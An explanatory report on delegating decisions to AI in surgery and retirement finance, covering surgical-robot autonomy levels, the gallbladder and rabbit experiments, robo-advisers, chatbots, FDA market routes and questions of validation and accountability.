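# Delegating surgery and retirement finance to AI: who validates the machine's decisions and who answers for its errors

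## What does it mean to delegate a decision to a machine?

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting software or a robot make a choice that a person would otherwise make. People routinely delegate low-stakes decisions to thermostats and spam filters, but many decisions in surgery and retirement saving are consequential, meaning they materially affect someone's health, money or rights and may be hard to reverse. In both fields, machines have begun to take over parts of such decisions, usually with a person assigned to approve the result or at least look at it.

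To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon first closes a duct and an artery with clips and cuts through them. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave this stage to a robot, which operated on pig gallbladders outside the body. A planning program issues short instructions in ordinary language, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a movement program turns each one into motion. The robot completed the stage without human intervention on all eight test organs, none of which had appeared in its training. It did make mistakes. In a video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier heads for both tubes at once, and the planning program then corrects it so that it clips only one. The machine both chose where to place the clip and corrected that choice without a surgeon.

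Suppose software sets how much a 67-year-old retiree with £300,000 in savings may withdraw each year, and the savings grow 2% a year faster than prices. If the software allows £12,000 a year, the money lasts 35 years, until the retiree is 102. If it allows £15,000, the money lasts just under 26 years, until the retiree is about 93. Neither figure is obviously wrong, because the better one depends on how long the retiree lives and how markets perform, which the software can only estimate.

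Each case raises four questions: who decided, who checked, who has to explain the result if it goes badly, and who pays for the damage. The answers can differ, though people often assume that one settles the rest. For example, the withdrawal software may decide while an adviser checks one account in fifty. A manager at the firm may have to explain the outcome to a regulator, and the retiree may bear the loss because nobody broke a rule.

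In clinical research, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI recommends, how far the work runs without input, and who approves risky actions and stays accountable. A single label for autonomy hides the differences between them. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery and training, says each automated function should also have a named supervisor, a list of the ways it can fail and a plan for handing control back.

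### Checking, explaining and paying

Verification means checking that a system was built to its specification, whether or not the specification is right, while validation means gathering evidence that the system does what its users need in the conditions where it will be used. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports results relevant to both, for a learned program that controlled a robot during appendix removal in live rabbits. The robot had to keep each instrument pivoting about a fixed point, and would abort if the error reached 5 mm. The error never exceeded 0.84 mm, which is a verification result. For validation, the relevant result is that the program finished the operation in three of four rabbits. In the fourth, a safeguard on the robot's joints stopped the arm before the program could act. The sample is small, and it provides no validation for human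 patients.

A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, the withdrawal software may apply a 5% rule exactly as its programmers wrote it, even though 5% is too much for this retiree. Medical regulators also divide validation itself into parts. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a talk by an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), shows analytical and clinical validation as separate stages of a device's development.

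Assurance is the testing, review, monitoring and documentation that justify confidence in a system. For a pension platform, it would include the supplier's tests, the firm's own monitoring and a log of every change to a customer's withdrawals. This work continues after launch because a model can become less reliable as markets and customers change. Mills (2026) writes in *AI and the future of retail financial services* that assurance for higher-risk uses "cannot be a one-off exercise". Sheldon Mills wrote this review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms.

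Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and face consequences for it. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, for example, financial firms assign each area of responsibility to a named manager, who must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in that area. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A manufacturer whose robot injures a patient through a faulty part may owe that patient money, even though the surgeon has to explain the injury to the family. Philosophers use the term responsibility gap for cases where a machine causes harm and no human seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

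### Six levels for surgical robots

An autonomy level describes how much a system decides and does without a human choosing or approving each step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea, which is older than modern AI, to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. The usual scale for surgery comes from *Medical robotics* (2017), in which Yang, Cambias and colleagues noted that self-driving cars had defined autonomy levels but medical robots did not. They offered six levels as one possible framework for discussion.

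At level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's commands, perhaps scaling down large hand movements. At level 1 the surgeon still has continuous control, but the robot gives some mechanical guidance, for instance by resisting movement into a forbidden region. At level 2 the surgeon's control is discrete rather than continuous. For example, the surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go and starts the task, and the robot sews while the surgeon watches and steps in if necessary.

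At level 3, the system plans the strategy, and a human either chooses from several options or approves the one the system has selected. At level 4, the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, which Yang and colleagues compare to a trainee surgeon operating under a senior one. At level 5, the robot performs an entire operation without a human. Yang and colleagues called this science fiction in 2017, and a 2026 review, *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, reports that nobody has achieved it yet.

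Specialists apply the definitions inconsistently. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. Their version of the scale starts at level 1, and they put 42 of the robots there because a surgeon controls them continuously. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. The disagreement over robots that mill bone for joint replacements matters more: Lee and colleagues place such a robot at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts the same kind of action at level 4. Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the phrase "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which Lee and colleagues read as stressing that cleared robots have no autonomy.

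The trouble is partly that one number has to cover several functions. A technical report on medical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, splits autonomy into four: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) uses this split to describe a surgical assistant that generates options while the surgeon keeps the main selection. The split also helps explain the dispute over bone milling, where the system generates the plan and executes the cut, and the surgeon selects and monitors. People who look mainly at the surgeon's approval will settle on level 3, while those who look mainly at the cutting may well say 4. Lee and colleagues fairly object that the technical report neglects how surgeons and robots interact in practice, but the four functions at least show what people are disagreeing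 about.

### Five roles for the human in finance

Mills describes autonomy in terms of the role left to the human, using roles from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). Their paper, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable system has low autonomy if its designers make it ask before every action, while a program with only a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

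As an operator, the human uses AI as a tool for a task the human defines. A collaborator plans and acts together with the AI. As a consultant, the human gives guidance while the AI takes the lead, though Mills is not quite consistent about this role. In the review's summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but in its diagram of the roles, the AI leads and asks for the human's preferences, which is closer to what Feng and colleagues meant. An approver authorises key steps that the AI has prepared. An observer sets limits in advance and monitors what the AI does within them.

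The table pairs the roles with the nearest surgical levels. The pension examples are illustrative. Lee and colleagues classified the surgical devices in every row except the last.

| Human role | Pension example | Nearest surgical level | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The retiree asks what a £15,000 withdrawal would do to the balance | 0 or 1 | da Vinci: the surgeon controls every movement of the instruments |
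| Collaborator | The retiree and the software draft a budget together and edit each other's figures | 2 | AquaBeam: once the treatment map is complete, a robotic waterjet removes prostate tissue |
| Consultant | The software builds a withdrawal plan and asks about preferences | 3 | Mona Lisa 2.0: the system proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy, which the user can customise |
| Approver | The software prepares next year's withdrawals and the retiree authorises them | 3 | TSolution One: the robot mills bone to a plan that the surgeon has reviewed |
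| Observer | The software changes the withdrawals every month within limits | 4, loosely | The robotic trainee that Yang and colleagues imagined; no robot cleared by 2023 reached this level |

The match is imprecise in several places. Level 3 covers both the consultant and the approver, so it doesn't distinguish a surgeon who chooses among four plans from one who approves a single plan. The difference matters because approving one plan is easier to do carelessly. Feng and colleagues worry about approvers who become rubber stamps. Psychologists call the underlying habit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

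The scales match least well at their highest levels. At level 4, the supervising surgeon is in the room and can take over. Mills's observer sets boundaries but may do nothing more than read a log afterwards. The observer that Feng and colleagues describe has even less power, with only an emergency off switch. Level 5 involves no human, and Mills's scale has no matching step.

The scales also treat scope differently. Level 5 requires a whole operation, whereas a person can count as an observer of even a very small task. The gallbladder robot ran without human intervention but performed only one stage of one procedure. Kim and colleagues call this "step-level autonomy", which has no counterpart among the six levels.

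The human whose role the scale describes also differs between surgery and finance. A patient under anaesthetic can't supervise anything, so in surgery that person is always a professional. In finance it can be the saver or an employee of the firm, and the two can have different roles towards the same software. An employee might approve each change to the withdrawal rules while the retiree only observes the payments. The retiree would learn very little from the label "human-approved", even though it would be accurate.

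Both scales roughly track how hard it is to say who answers for an outcome. Mills expects the UK's accountability rules to work well for the first three roles and to come under strain with approvers and observers. Neither scale measures danger. Lee and colleagues say that risk depends on the procedure, and a level 1 robot near a major artery may well be more dangerous than a level 3 robot transplanting hair.

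### The parties

In surgery, the patient consents and bears any injury. The surgeon decides, or supervises the machine that does. The hospital buys and maintains the robot and chooses who may use it, and the manufacturer designs and updates it. A device regulator, in the United States the FDA, examines the device before anyone may sell it, a process called premarket review. The FDA leaves regulation of the practice of medicine to the profession. Yang and colleagues point out that a robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, would be practising medicine as well as being a device. They suggest that one option is for the FDA to certify the machine and for the medical establishment to license it, as it licenses surgeons.

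Roles in retirement finance are less settled. The saver owns the money or has a claim on it. Recommendations may come from a human adviser or a robo-adviser, a service that uses software to recommend or manage investments with little human involvement. In a workplace scheme, an employer or a board of trustees often chooses the investments on offer. Some of these parties owe the saver a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care in the saver's interest. The saver may never have heard of the company that supplies the software.

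A financial regulator such as the FCA mostly authorises firms and activities, and does not usually examine an investment algorithm before customers use it. Its authority ends at the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need its authorisation from those that do not. A general-purpose chatbot that suggests a withdrawal rate for retirement savings may fall outside that perimeter. In a survey for the Mills review, about 26% of UK adults trusted such tools for financial advice, and few knew that the formal routes to compensation would not apply.

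### How errors differ

A surgeon cannot undo a cut to a duct, and *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which ran a version of the gallbladder program in simulation, lists cutting the wrong tube among the program's failures. A withdrawal rate that is too high can be lowered the next year, although the money already spent is gone. Reversibility also varies within each sector. Moving savings between two funds is easy to undo, but buying an annuity (an income for life in exchange for a lump sum) usually isn't. Human approval doesn't change whether an action can be undone, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a property of the action itself.

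The time available to step in differs even more. In the three completed rabbit operations, the program had control for 15 to 34 seconds and fired the cutting current for 3 to 5 of them, issuing commands five times a second. Agler lists as one risk of autonomous devices that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. The retiree has months to object to a bad withdrawal plan, but nothing prompts an objection.

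An error in retirement software can take years to notice, whereas a bleeding artery is visible at once and many other surgical injuries make the patient ill within days. If the software mistakenly has a retiree with £300,000 withdraw £15,000 a year instead of £12,000, the account holds about £253,000 after five years instead of £269,000. An ordinary bad year in the markets could produce the same 6% gap, so the retiree would have little reason to suspect the software. By the time the shortfall is plain, two decades later, going back to work is unlikely to be an option.

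Errors also spread differently. A surgical robot operates on one patient at a time, so even if every robot of that model has the same flaw, the injuries happen one by one and the first few can serve as a warning. Withdrawal software can apply the same mistaken rule to every account overnight. If it overpays 100,000 retirees by £3,000 a year each, it withdraws £300 million too much from their savings every year, yet each retiree sees only a slightly high payment. Mills adds that many firms may rely on the same few AI suppliers, so a fault could reach many customers at several firms before anyone detects it.

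Both sectors have exceptions to these tendencies. A robot that mills a hip socket at a slightly wrong angle may leave a joint that wears out years early, a slow and hidden error more typical of pensions. If software sends a retiree's whole fund to the wrong account, the retiree could spot the error the same day.

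## What do machines already decide in operating rooms and retirement saving?

Most robots in today's operating rooms make no decisions. The surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot's arms repeat those movements inside the patient. According to *Surgery 4.0*, most of what people call robotic surgery is remote control of this kind. The da Vinci is the most familiar of these systems, and *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* cites the manufacturer's count of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025. In September 2026 the manufacturer, Intuitive, announced European clearance for a da Vinci 5 feature, force feedback, that lets surgeons feel how hard an instrument is pressing. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports the clearance and adds that surgeons still control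 the operation in hospitals.

News coverage often blurs the difference between remote control and autonomy. In July 2026, two humanoid robots from a University of California San Diego laboratory operated on pigs (ABC News, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026). Curl (2026) covered the surgeries under the headline *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, but the article explains that skilled surgeons controlled the robots' movements remotely. A robot's autonomy depends on whether a person or a program chooses each movement, not on whether a surgeon is in the room.

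### What authorised surgical robots do alone

Programs choose movements in some authorised devices. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues classified, seven can operate without the surgeon's continuous control. Four of these, at level 2 on the autonomy scale, carry out a preprogrammed task. The other three, at level 3, also generate a plan for the individual patient. One mills bone, one guides prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles for transplants.

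For a hip or knee replacement, the planning software of a robot called TSolution One designs the procedure around the patient's anatomy. The surgeon reviews the design and settles which bone to remove before any cutting starts. In the operating room, the surgeon registers the bone by matching points on it to the same points in the plan. The robot then mills the cavity for the implant by itself while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor. This method suits bone because bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, whereas a gallbladder shifts and stretches when an instrument touches it.

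The table lists the main functions that machines already perform alone on patients. The surgeon or another clinician can stop the machine in every case.

| Function | What the machine does | What the clinician does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the camera | Senhance moves the camera automatically or follows the surgeon's gaze | Performs the operation | Lee and colleagues |
| Threading a catheter | CorPath GRX makes set movements that help to steer it | Controls the rest with a joystick and touch screen | Lee and colleagues |
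| Removing prostate tissue | AquaBeam directs a waterjet over a mapped area | Completes the map from camera and ultrasound images | Lee and colleagues |
| Harvesting hair follicles | ARTAS iX tracks each follicle and adjusts when the patient moves | Reviews the plan and supervises | Lee and colleagues |
| Milling bone | TSolution One designs a plan and cuts to it | Reviews the plan, registers the bone and watches | Lee and colleagues |
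| Correcting eyesight | Lasers cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath | Sets the parameters, docks the eye to the laser and supervises | *Surgery 4.0* |
| Treating a brain target with radiation | The robot delivers a planned dose | Supervises the delivery | *Surgery 4.0* |

Few of these machines rely on AI in the current sense for their autonomy. Most use closed-loop control, in which a program repeatedly measures the machine's position and corrects it towards a fixed target, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the FDA's records, Lee and colleagues found machine-learning features in only two of the 49 robots, where the software helped with registration, camera control and measurement. Manufacturers advertised such features for three more robots without mentioning them in the FDA summaries. The review ends in December 2023. Until then, the robots that cut tissue by themselves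 mostly followed a plan that a surgeon had approved.

Dental robots can follow such a plan closely. A robot described in *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* (2026) works out the position, angle and depth of each implant from a scan, then tracks small movements of the patient's head with an infrared camera while it drills the jaw and inserts the implants. In *Clinical Accuracy and Patient Experience Following Robotic-Assisted Full-Arch Implant Rehabilitation* (2026), a similar robot called Yakebot placed 36 implants in six patients who had no teeth. On average, the implants ended up 0.45 mm from the planned position at the top and 0.47 mm at the tip, with an angular error of 1.3 degrees. No operation reverted to conventional surgery. The measurements compare each implant with the plan, so they don't show whether the plan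 was the best one for the patient.

Surgeons do more of the work themselves in spinal surgery, where a small slip can injure nerves. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* (2026) finds that most established systems only position or constrain a guide, and the surgeon drills and inserts the screws. One research robot has removed part of a vertebra autonomously, but only in cadavers.

Automated camera control may spread faster, because the surgeon notices immediately when a camera points the wrong way, and the error is only a nuisance. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026) describes a system that recognises the stage of the operation, the instruments and the tissue, and moves the camera to suit. It made decisions throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects, none of which involved cutting. Surgeons had a consistently better view than with a human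 assistant and reported a lower workload.

### The gallbladder experiment

*SRT-H*, the gallbladder experiment, went further because the robot had no surgeon-approved plan of where to cut. Its planning and movement programs worked from camera images alone. The stage they performed has 17 tasks, such as grabbing the gallbladder, placing the second clip on the left tube and cutting between clips.

Both programs learned by imitation. Researchers recorded the camera images and arm movements while people operated a da Vinci robot on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. The recordings total about 17 hours, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the experiment. Annotators divided them into short clips and labelled each with its task. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, which reuses the data, reports 16,506 recordings, while the *SRT-H* project page gives a rounder figure of 18,000.

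In some recordings, an operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example with the gripper beside the gallbladder instead of around it, and then demonstrated how to recover. These recordings gave the program examples to copy after an error, which perfect demonstrations could not provide. Each recovery was labeled with an instruction, such as "move right arm to the right."

While the robot operates, the planning program (the "high-level policy") processes the five most recent images from the main camera every three seconds. It produces the next task, a corrective instruction and a yes-or-no flag for whether a correction is needed. The movement program (the "low-level policy") receives the corrective instruction if the flag is yes and the task otherwise. It uses that instruction and images from the main camera and two cameras on the robot's wrists to generate roughly the next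 two seconds of motion.

If the task is to grab the gallbladder and the gripper closes on nothing, the next images show an empty gripper. The planner then sets the flag to yes and issues the instruction "move the left gripper closer to me". Once the movement program has made that small adjustment and the gripper is in a good position, the flag returns to no and the planner issues the original task again. Because the two programs communicate in ordinary language, a person can also take over from the planner. ZME Science reports that a surgeon can override the robot by voice or touchscreen, without touching the controls that move its arms.

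The planner chose the right next task 97% of the time and set the correction flag properly 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction, out of 18 possible kinds, only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed because a poor correction was seldom final, as the planner reassessed three seconds later and could issue another. On average, the robot corrected itself about six times per organ.

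Recovery matters more as an operation gets longer. A robot that completed each of 17 tasks with 99% reliability but could never recover from a failure would finish all 17 about 84% of the time. At 95% reliability per task, it would finish about 42% of the time. Splitting a long job between a planner and a movement program seems to help elsewhere too. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (2026) describes a simulation platform on which divided programs completed more than half of long procedures, where undivided programs failed.

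The robot completed all 17 tasks on the eight test organs, and it also coped when the researchers changed its starting position or added a blood-like dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. The researchers also compared it with one expert surgeon. They modified the instruments to mimic clipping and cutting without damaging the organ, so that both could operate on the same tissue. The robot's movements were shorter and smoother than the surgeon's, but it took nearly 41% longer.

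These results don't establish that the robot could operate on a patient, and eight successes are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. Dye could change the organs' colour, but they had no circulation and couldn't bleed. They didn't move with breathing, and no surrounding organs blocked the view. The wrist cameras were too bulky for the small openings used in keyhole surgery. People still loaded the clips and changed the instruments, as a nurse would, while the robot paused.

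Descriptions of the experiment often overstate what it showed. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told the Guardian that it was "really a full procedure", but according to the project page, the work covers the clipping and cutting portions of gallbladder removal. ZME Science puts the robot at level 4, which seems high for a machine that handled one stage on an organ outside the body.

### Living animals and people

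Robots had operated autonomously on living animals years earlier. In 2016 the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched together the cut ends of a pig's intestine under supervision (*From the operating room to the cloud*, 2026). A later version did the same through keyhole openings in four pigs, and *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that its stitches were more evenly spaced than those of expert surgeons. STAR relied on a special camera, fluorescent markers on the tissue and handwritten rules. The gallbladder robot used an ordinary da Vinci and learned from recordings, so its approach is, in principle, easier to extend to other operations.

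Learned programs have since been used on live animals. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), a program controlled one instrument during surgery on live pigs while a human surgeon held another. The program did the work of an assistant, reaching for the bowel, grasping it and pulling it taut.

In the rabbit experiment in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, the program cut tissue itself. It had learned from 849 demonstrations, about 135 minutes of recordings, that a surgeon performed on four live rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments. It then operated on four other rabbits and completed three of the appendix removals. The cutting current could switch on only if the operator had enabled it and the program requested it twice in a row with the instrument's jaw closed. All four animals survived the week of observation, including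 the one whose operation the surgeon finished by hand.

The rabbit program made fewer decisions than the gallbladder robot. A surgeon pressed a key to select the next phase of the operation, because the phase-recognition software had stopped working properly with the camera used for the live operations. Its labels matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. Recognising the phase seems easy when the test images resemble the training images, as they did for the gallbladders, but here a change of camera was enough to make it fail.

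The researchers working with rabbits also tried training the program first on 533 demonstrations from dead rabbits. This reduced its errors when live recordings were scarce, but made almost no difference once it had the full set of live recordings. They concluded that a program for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. One experiment on a handful of rabbits can't establish this, but if it also holds for gallbladders, the thousands of recordings used to train *SRT-H* may be of limited help in a living patient.

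In people, the strongest claim of autonomy again involves bone. In July 2025 Monogram Technologies said it had used a robotic saw to complete the first "fully autonomous" knee replacement on a patient, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. MedTech Dive reports that the operation was part of a trial of 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up. The company's description probably refers to the bone cuts rather than the whole operation. ORTHOWORLD calls both the semi-autonomous and the fully autonomous versions of the system "surgeon-guided".

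Only the semi-autonomous version of Monogram's robot has FDA clearance, which it received in March 2025. Zimmer Biomet (2025), which bought Monogram, says it wants to be the first orthopaedic company to offer a fully autonomous robot. ORTHOWORLD reports that the cleared version is expected to launch with Zimmer Biomet's implants in early 2027. In October 2026, *From the operating room to the cloud* described the evidence for AI that performs parts of soft-tissue operations as still mostly preclinical, meaning it comes from laboratory and animal studies.

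### How a robo-adviser invests

Software has handled retirement savings with little supervision for years. Much of it works like the bone-milling robot, carrying out a plan that people have already settled. A typical robo-adviser starts with a questionnaire about the saver's age, income, savings, planned retirement date and how they would react if their investments fell sharply. The software converts the answers into a risk score and uses it to select one of a small number of ready-made portfolios.

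A 45-year-old with £80,000 might get a questionnaire score that leads to a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Slightly bolder answers might have led to 80% in shares. If shares then fell by 30% while bonds held steady, the first portfolio would lose £14,400 and the second £19,200. The questionnaire determines most of the risk the saver takes, though they may think of it as a formality. The firm's staff decided long before which score leads to which portfolio.

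The next job is rebalancing, which means buying and selling to restore the chosen mix. The saver starts with £48,000 in shares and £32,000 in bonds. If the shares rise by 25%, they are worth £60,000 and make up about 65% of the account. A program that allows a drift of five percentage points would now sell £4,800 of shares and buy bonds, which brings the shares back to 60%. It does this without predicting market movements. No one has to approve the trade, and the saver may not notice it.

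Withdrawals in retirement call for harder choices. If the retiree from earlier, who has £300,000 and draws £12,000 a year, holds 60% of the money in shares, a 20% fall in shares reduces the account to £264,000. A program with a fixed-income rule keeps paying £12,000, now about 4.5% of the account. One that pays 4% of the current balance cuts the income to £10,560, or £120 less each month. The fixed rule maintains this year's spending but uses up the savings faster than the percentage rule. Either program would be working as designed, so the important decision is which rule to use, and the retiree may never have realised there was a choice.

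A workplace pension's default fund, which holds the money of members who don't choose an investment, makes even fewer distinctions between savers. Many default funds move from shares into bonds on a schedule as retirement approaches, for instance from 80% in shares at age 45 to 40% at 65, or two percentage points a year. Two colleagues of the same age get the same mix, even if one owns a house outright and the other has large debts. A robo-adviser's questionnaire could at least cover the debts, but the default also works for people who would never fill one in.

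### Chatbots that answer pension questions

A saver describes their situation to a general-purpose chatbot in their own words, and the chatbot composes an answer that the saver then has to act on. The chatbot has no fixed questionnaire or short list of portfolios, so it is far more flexible than a robo-adviser but also harder to predict. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, points out that there are few ways to enter a share price of $45.28 into a conventional program, while a question to a chatbot can take countless forms. Two savers in the same position might get different advice because they phrased their questions differently.

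Vereckey's *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* reports the views of Lo, who has studied chatbots for retirement planning since OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in November 2022. Lo was sceptical at first but became much more optimistic after GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. He now considers AI good at explaining trade-offs, exploring scenarios, coaching people through bad markets and reasoning about portfolios. He thinks it is close to tailoring advice to the individual, "if not already there". He considers it weak on precise tax planning, exact arithmetic and the finer points of regulation, and notes that it owes the user no fiduciary duty.

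In one comparison, Lo asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 what to do after losing more than 25% of one's life savings in the stock market. GPT-3.5 gave mostly reasonable advice in a neutral tone, with one suggestion that would have been wrong for most investors. GPT-5.2 began by sympathising and offering to slow things down, and Lo said the results "blew me away". A calm reply may well stop a frightened saver from selling everything at the bottom of the market. But a kind reply can still be wrong about tax, and a single question provides little evidence of how often that happens. Lo gives an expert's judgement of the models' strengths and weaknesses, but no error rate for either.

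Measuring a chatbot's accuracy would require many questions, asked in different words, with answers that a tester can mark. Some retirement questions have one correct answer, such as how long £300,000 lasts if a retiree withdraws £15,000 a year and the savings grow at a given rate. Whether the retiree should withdraw that much has no single correct answer, but a tester could check whether the chatbot asked about health, a partner's income and other savings before recommending anything. A chatbot might do well on the first kind of question and badly on the second, so a single accuracy score could mislead.

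Any such verdict also goes out of date quickly. Mills counts more than 20 frontier models released between late 2025 and July 2026, when his review appeared. Lo's complaint about arithmetic is probably the most outdated, since a chatbot can pass a calculation to an ordinary program. Tax is a different problem, because the right answer depends on current rules and on facts the user may not think to mention.

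Lo suggests asking the chatbot why it might be wrong, what it is assuming and what information is missing. These are sensible habits, and the last question can bring out facts the user left out. He also recommends having several AI systems criticise one another's conclusions. That helps less if the systems share a mistake, and Mills warns that firms and consumers may come to rely on similar models and data. Lo says users need to be educated because they bear the responsibility, which is hard on people who turn to a chatbot because they don't understand pensions.

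### Agents that move money, and who wants them

With a chatbot, the saver still has to log in and make the change, but an AI agent with access to the account can do it for them. It might find a better account for £20,000 that is earning almost no interest, transfer the money, and repeat the search every week. Mills sees a large market for this service, with about £300 billion in the UK held in low-interest accounts. An agent may decide which product to buy and when, whereas a robo-adviser's rebalancing program restores a mix of investments that someone has already selected.

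Mills reports that financial firms have mostly used AI for specific tasks with a human involved, but are now piloting and introducing more autonomous systems. He expects consumers to have agents that act on their behalf "soon", but thinks few parts of financial services will ever become entirely autonomous. He also raises a possibility with no close parallel in surgery. If enough people had agents that constantly moved their money to the best offer, the agents together could change the prices and products that banks and insurers offer to everyone.

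The survey for his review found that one in five UK adults are already open to AI making decisions for them. Interest was strongest where choices feel complex or high-stakes, particularly in debt advice, pensions and investments. This may be because people find these decisions hardest and have nobody to ask. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, so for many people the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no advice.

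However, the 9% measures what people do, while the one in five measures what they say they would accept. The roughly 26% who trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice may include people who have never asked one about a pension. Someone can also trust a chatbot to explain an annuity without wanting it to buy one. Mills's research found that people would need to be satisfied about trust, control and access before adopting AI agents for their finances.

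## How is a surgical machine tested before and after it may operate?

The amount of evidence the FDA requires before a company may sell a surgical robot depends mainly on the device's risk class. Agler lists Class I for low risk, Class II for moderate risk and Class III for high risk. An ordinary scalpel is in Class I, and most surgical robots are in Class II.

One of Agler's examples is Maestro, a robot from Moon Surgical that moves the camera during an operation. Its software recognises the surgeon's instruments in the image and keeps a chosen one centred. If the manufacturer of a similar robot later taught it to hold tissue out of the way, and then to clip and cut a duct, the arms might hardly change, but the new tasks could change the robot's route to market and the tests it must pass.

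### Three routes to the market

Most surgical robots reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer picks a device already on the market, known as the predicate, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and that the difference doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDAnews notes that the da Vinci entered the market as an equivalent of laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery devices.

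A 510(k) clearance therefore rests on a comparison with an earlier device, called the predicate. It doesn't establish that patients do better with the new device than without it, and many submissions contain bench tests but no clinical trial. Small differences can add up when each new device uses the previous one as its predicate.

The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The FDA writes a new regulation for that type of device, often with special controls such as particular tests or warnings, and later devices can use the first as their predicate. AquaBeam, the robotic waterjet for prostate tissue, took this route in 2017.

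A Class III device generally needs premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials. The lasers that reshape the cornea went through this process. Agler also lists a humanitarian exemption for conditions that affect fewer than 8,000 people a year in the United States, provided the probable benefit outweighs the risk.

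Agler tells manufacturers that adding autonomy to a Class II device may mean it needs premarket approval. The equivalence test helps explain why. A camera robot's mistakes are only a nuisance, but a clipping robot might close the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. Comparing it with a camera holder can't show whether it can tell that duct from the one it should clip in an inflamed abdomen. Because this question is new, the FDA could refuse the 510(k). The manufacturer could then try De Novo if special controls would contain the risk, and would otherwise need premarket approval.

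Autonomy doesn't always have this effect. For example, the FDA has cleared a level 3 robot that mills bone. Autonomy levels have no legal force in the US, where a device's intended use and any new risks it poses matter more. Because a surgeon reviews the milling plan, the FDA can also examine how accurately the robot cuts without assessing whether it makes good decisions.

Some medical software needs no FDA review. Agler explains that a program that supports clinical decisions is not legally a device if it meets four conditions: it does not process medical images or signals from the body, it works with medical information, it makes its recommendations to a health professional, and the professional can review the basis for them. A program that suggests an antibiotic before surgery might qualify, but one that finds the bile duct in a camera image could not.

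### From a list of hazards to the first patients

Manufacturers normally base their safety work on ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. For each hazard, the manufacturer estimates how likely harm is and how severe it would be, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and reduces it if not. Under the standard, a safer design takes priority over an added safeguard, which takes priority over a warning in the manual.

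One hazard of the clipping robot is that it could put a clip on the wrong duct. A safer design might physically prevent the clip applier from closing outside a region the surgeon has marked. The robot might also pause for the surgeon to confirm the target. The company must then check whether these safeguards create new hazards. For example, surgeons could get into the habit of agreeing without looking if the robot asks for confirmation every few seconds. The company must also keep revising its risk estimates after the robot goes on sale.

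ISO 14971 leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator can dispute that limit. Estimating the likelihood of harm is also harder for a learned program than for a motor. Engineers can wear out a hundred motors and count the failures, but the program's failures depend on what the camera shows.

Agler lists several kinds of test that can help reduce the risks of autonomy to an acceptable level. Bench tests use artificial models, simulations or organs outside the body. They are cheap to repeat, and engineers can deliberately provoke faults, for instance by cutting off the camera image as the clip applier closes. They work well for verification but provide little information about living tissue. The tests on eight gallbladders in the *SRT-H* experiment were bench tests.

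Animal studies also test how a robot handles bleeding and breathing, and how well the animal heals afterward. But laboratory pigs are mostly young and healthy, while people who need their gallbladder out often have inflammation or scars from earlier surgery. A robot could do well in every pig and still struggle with inflamed or scarred patients, who most need a careful surgeon.

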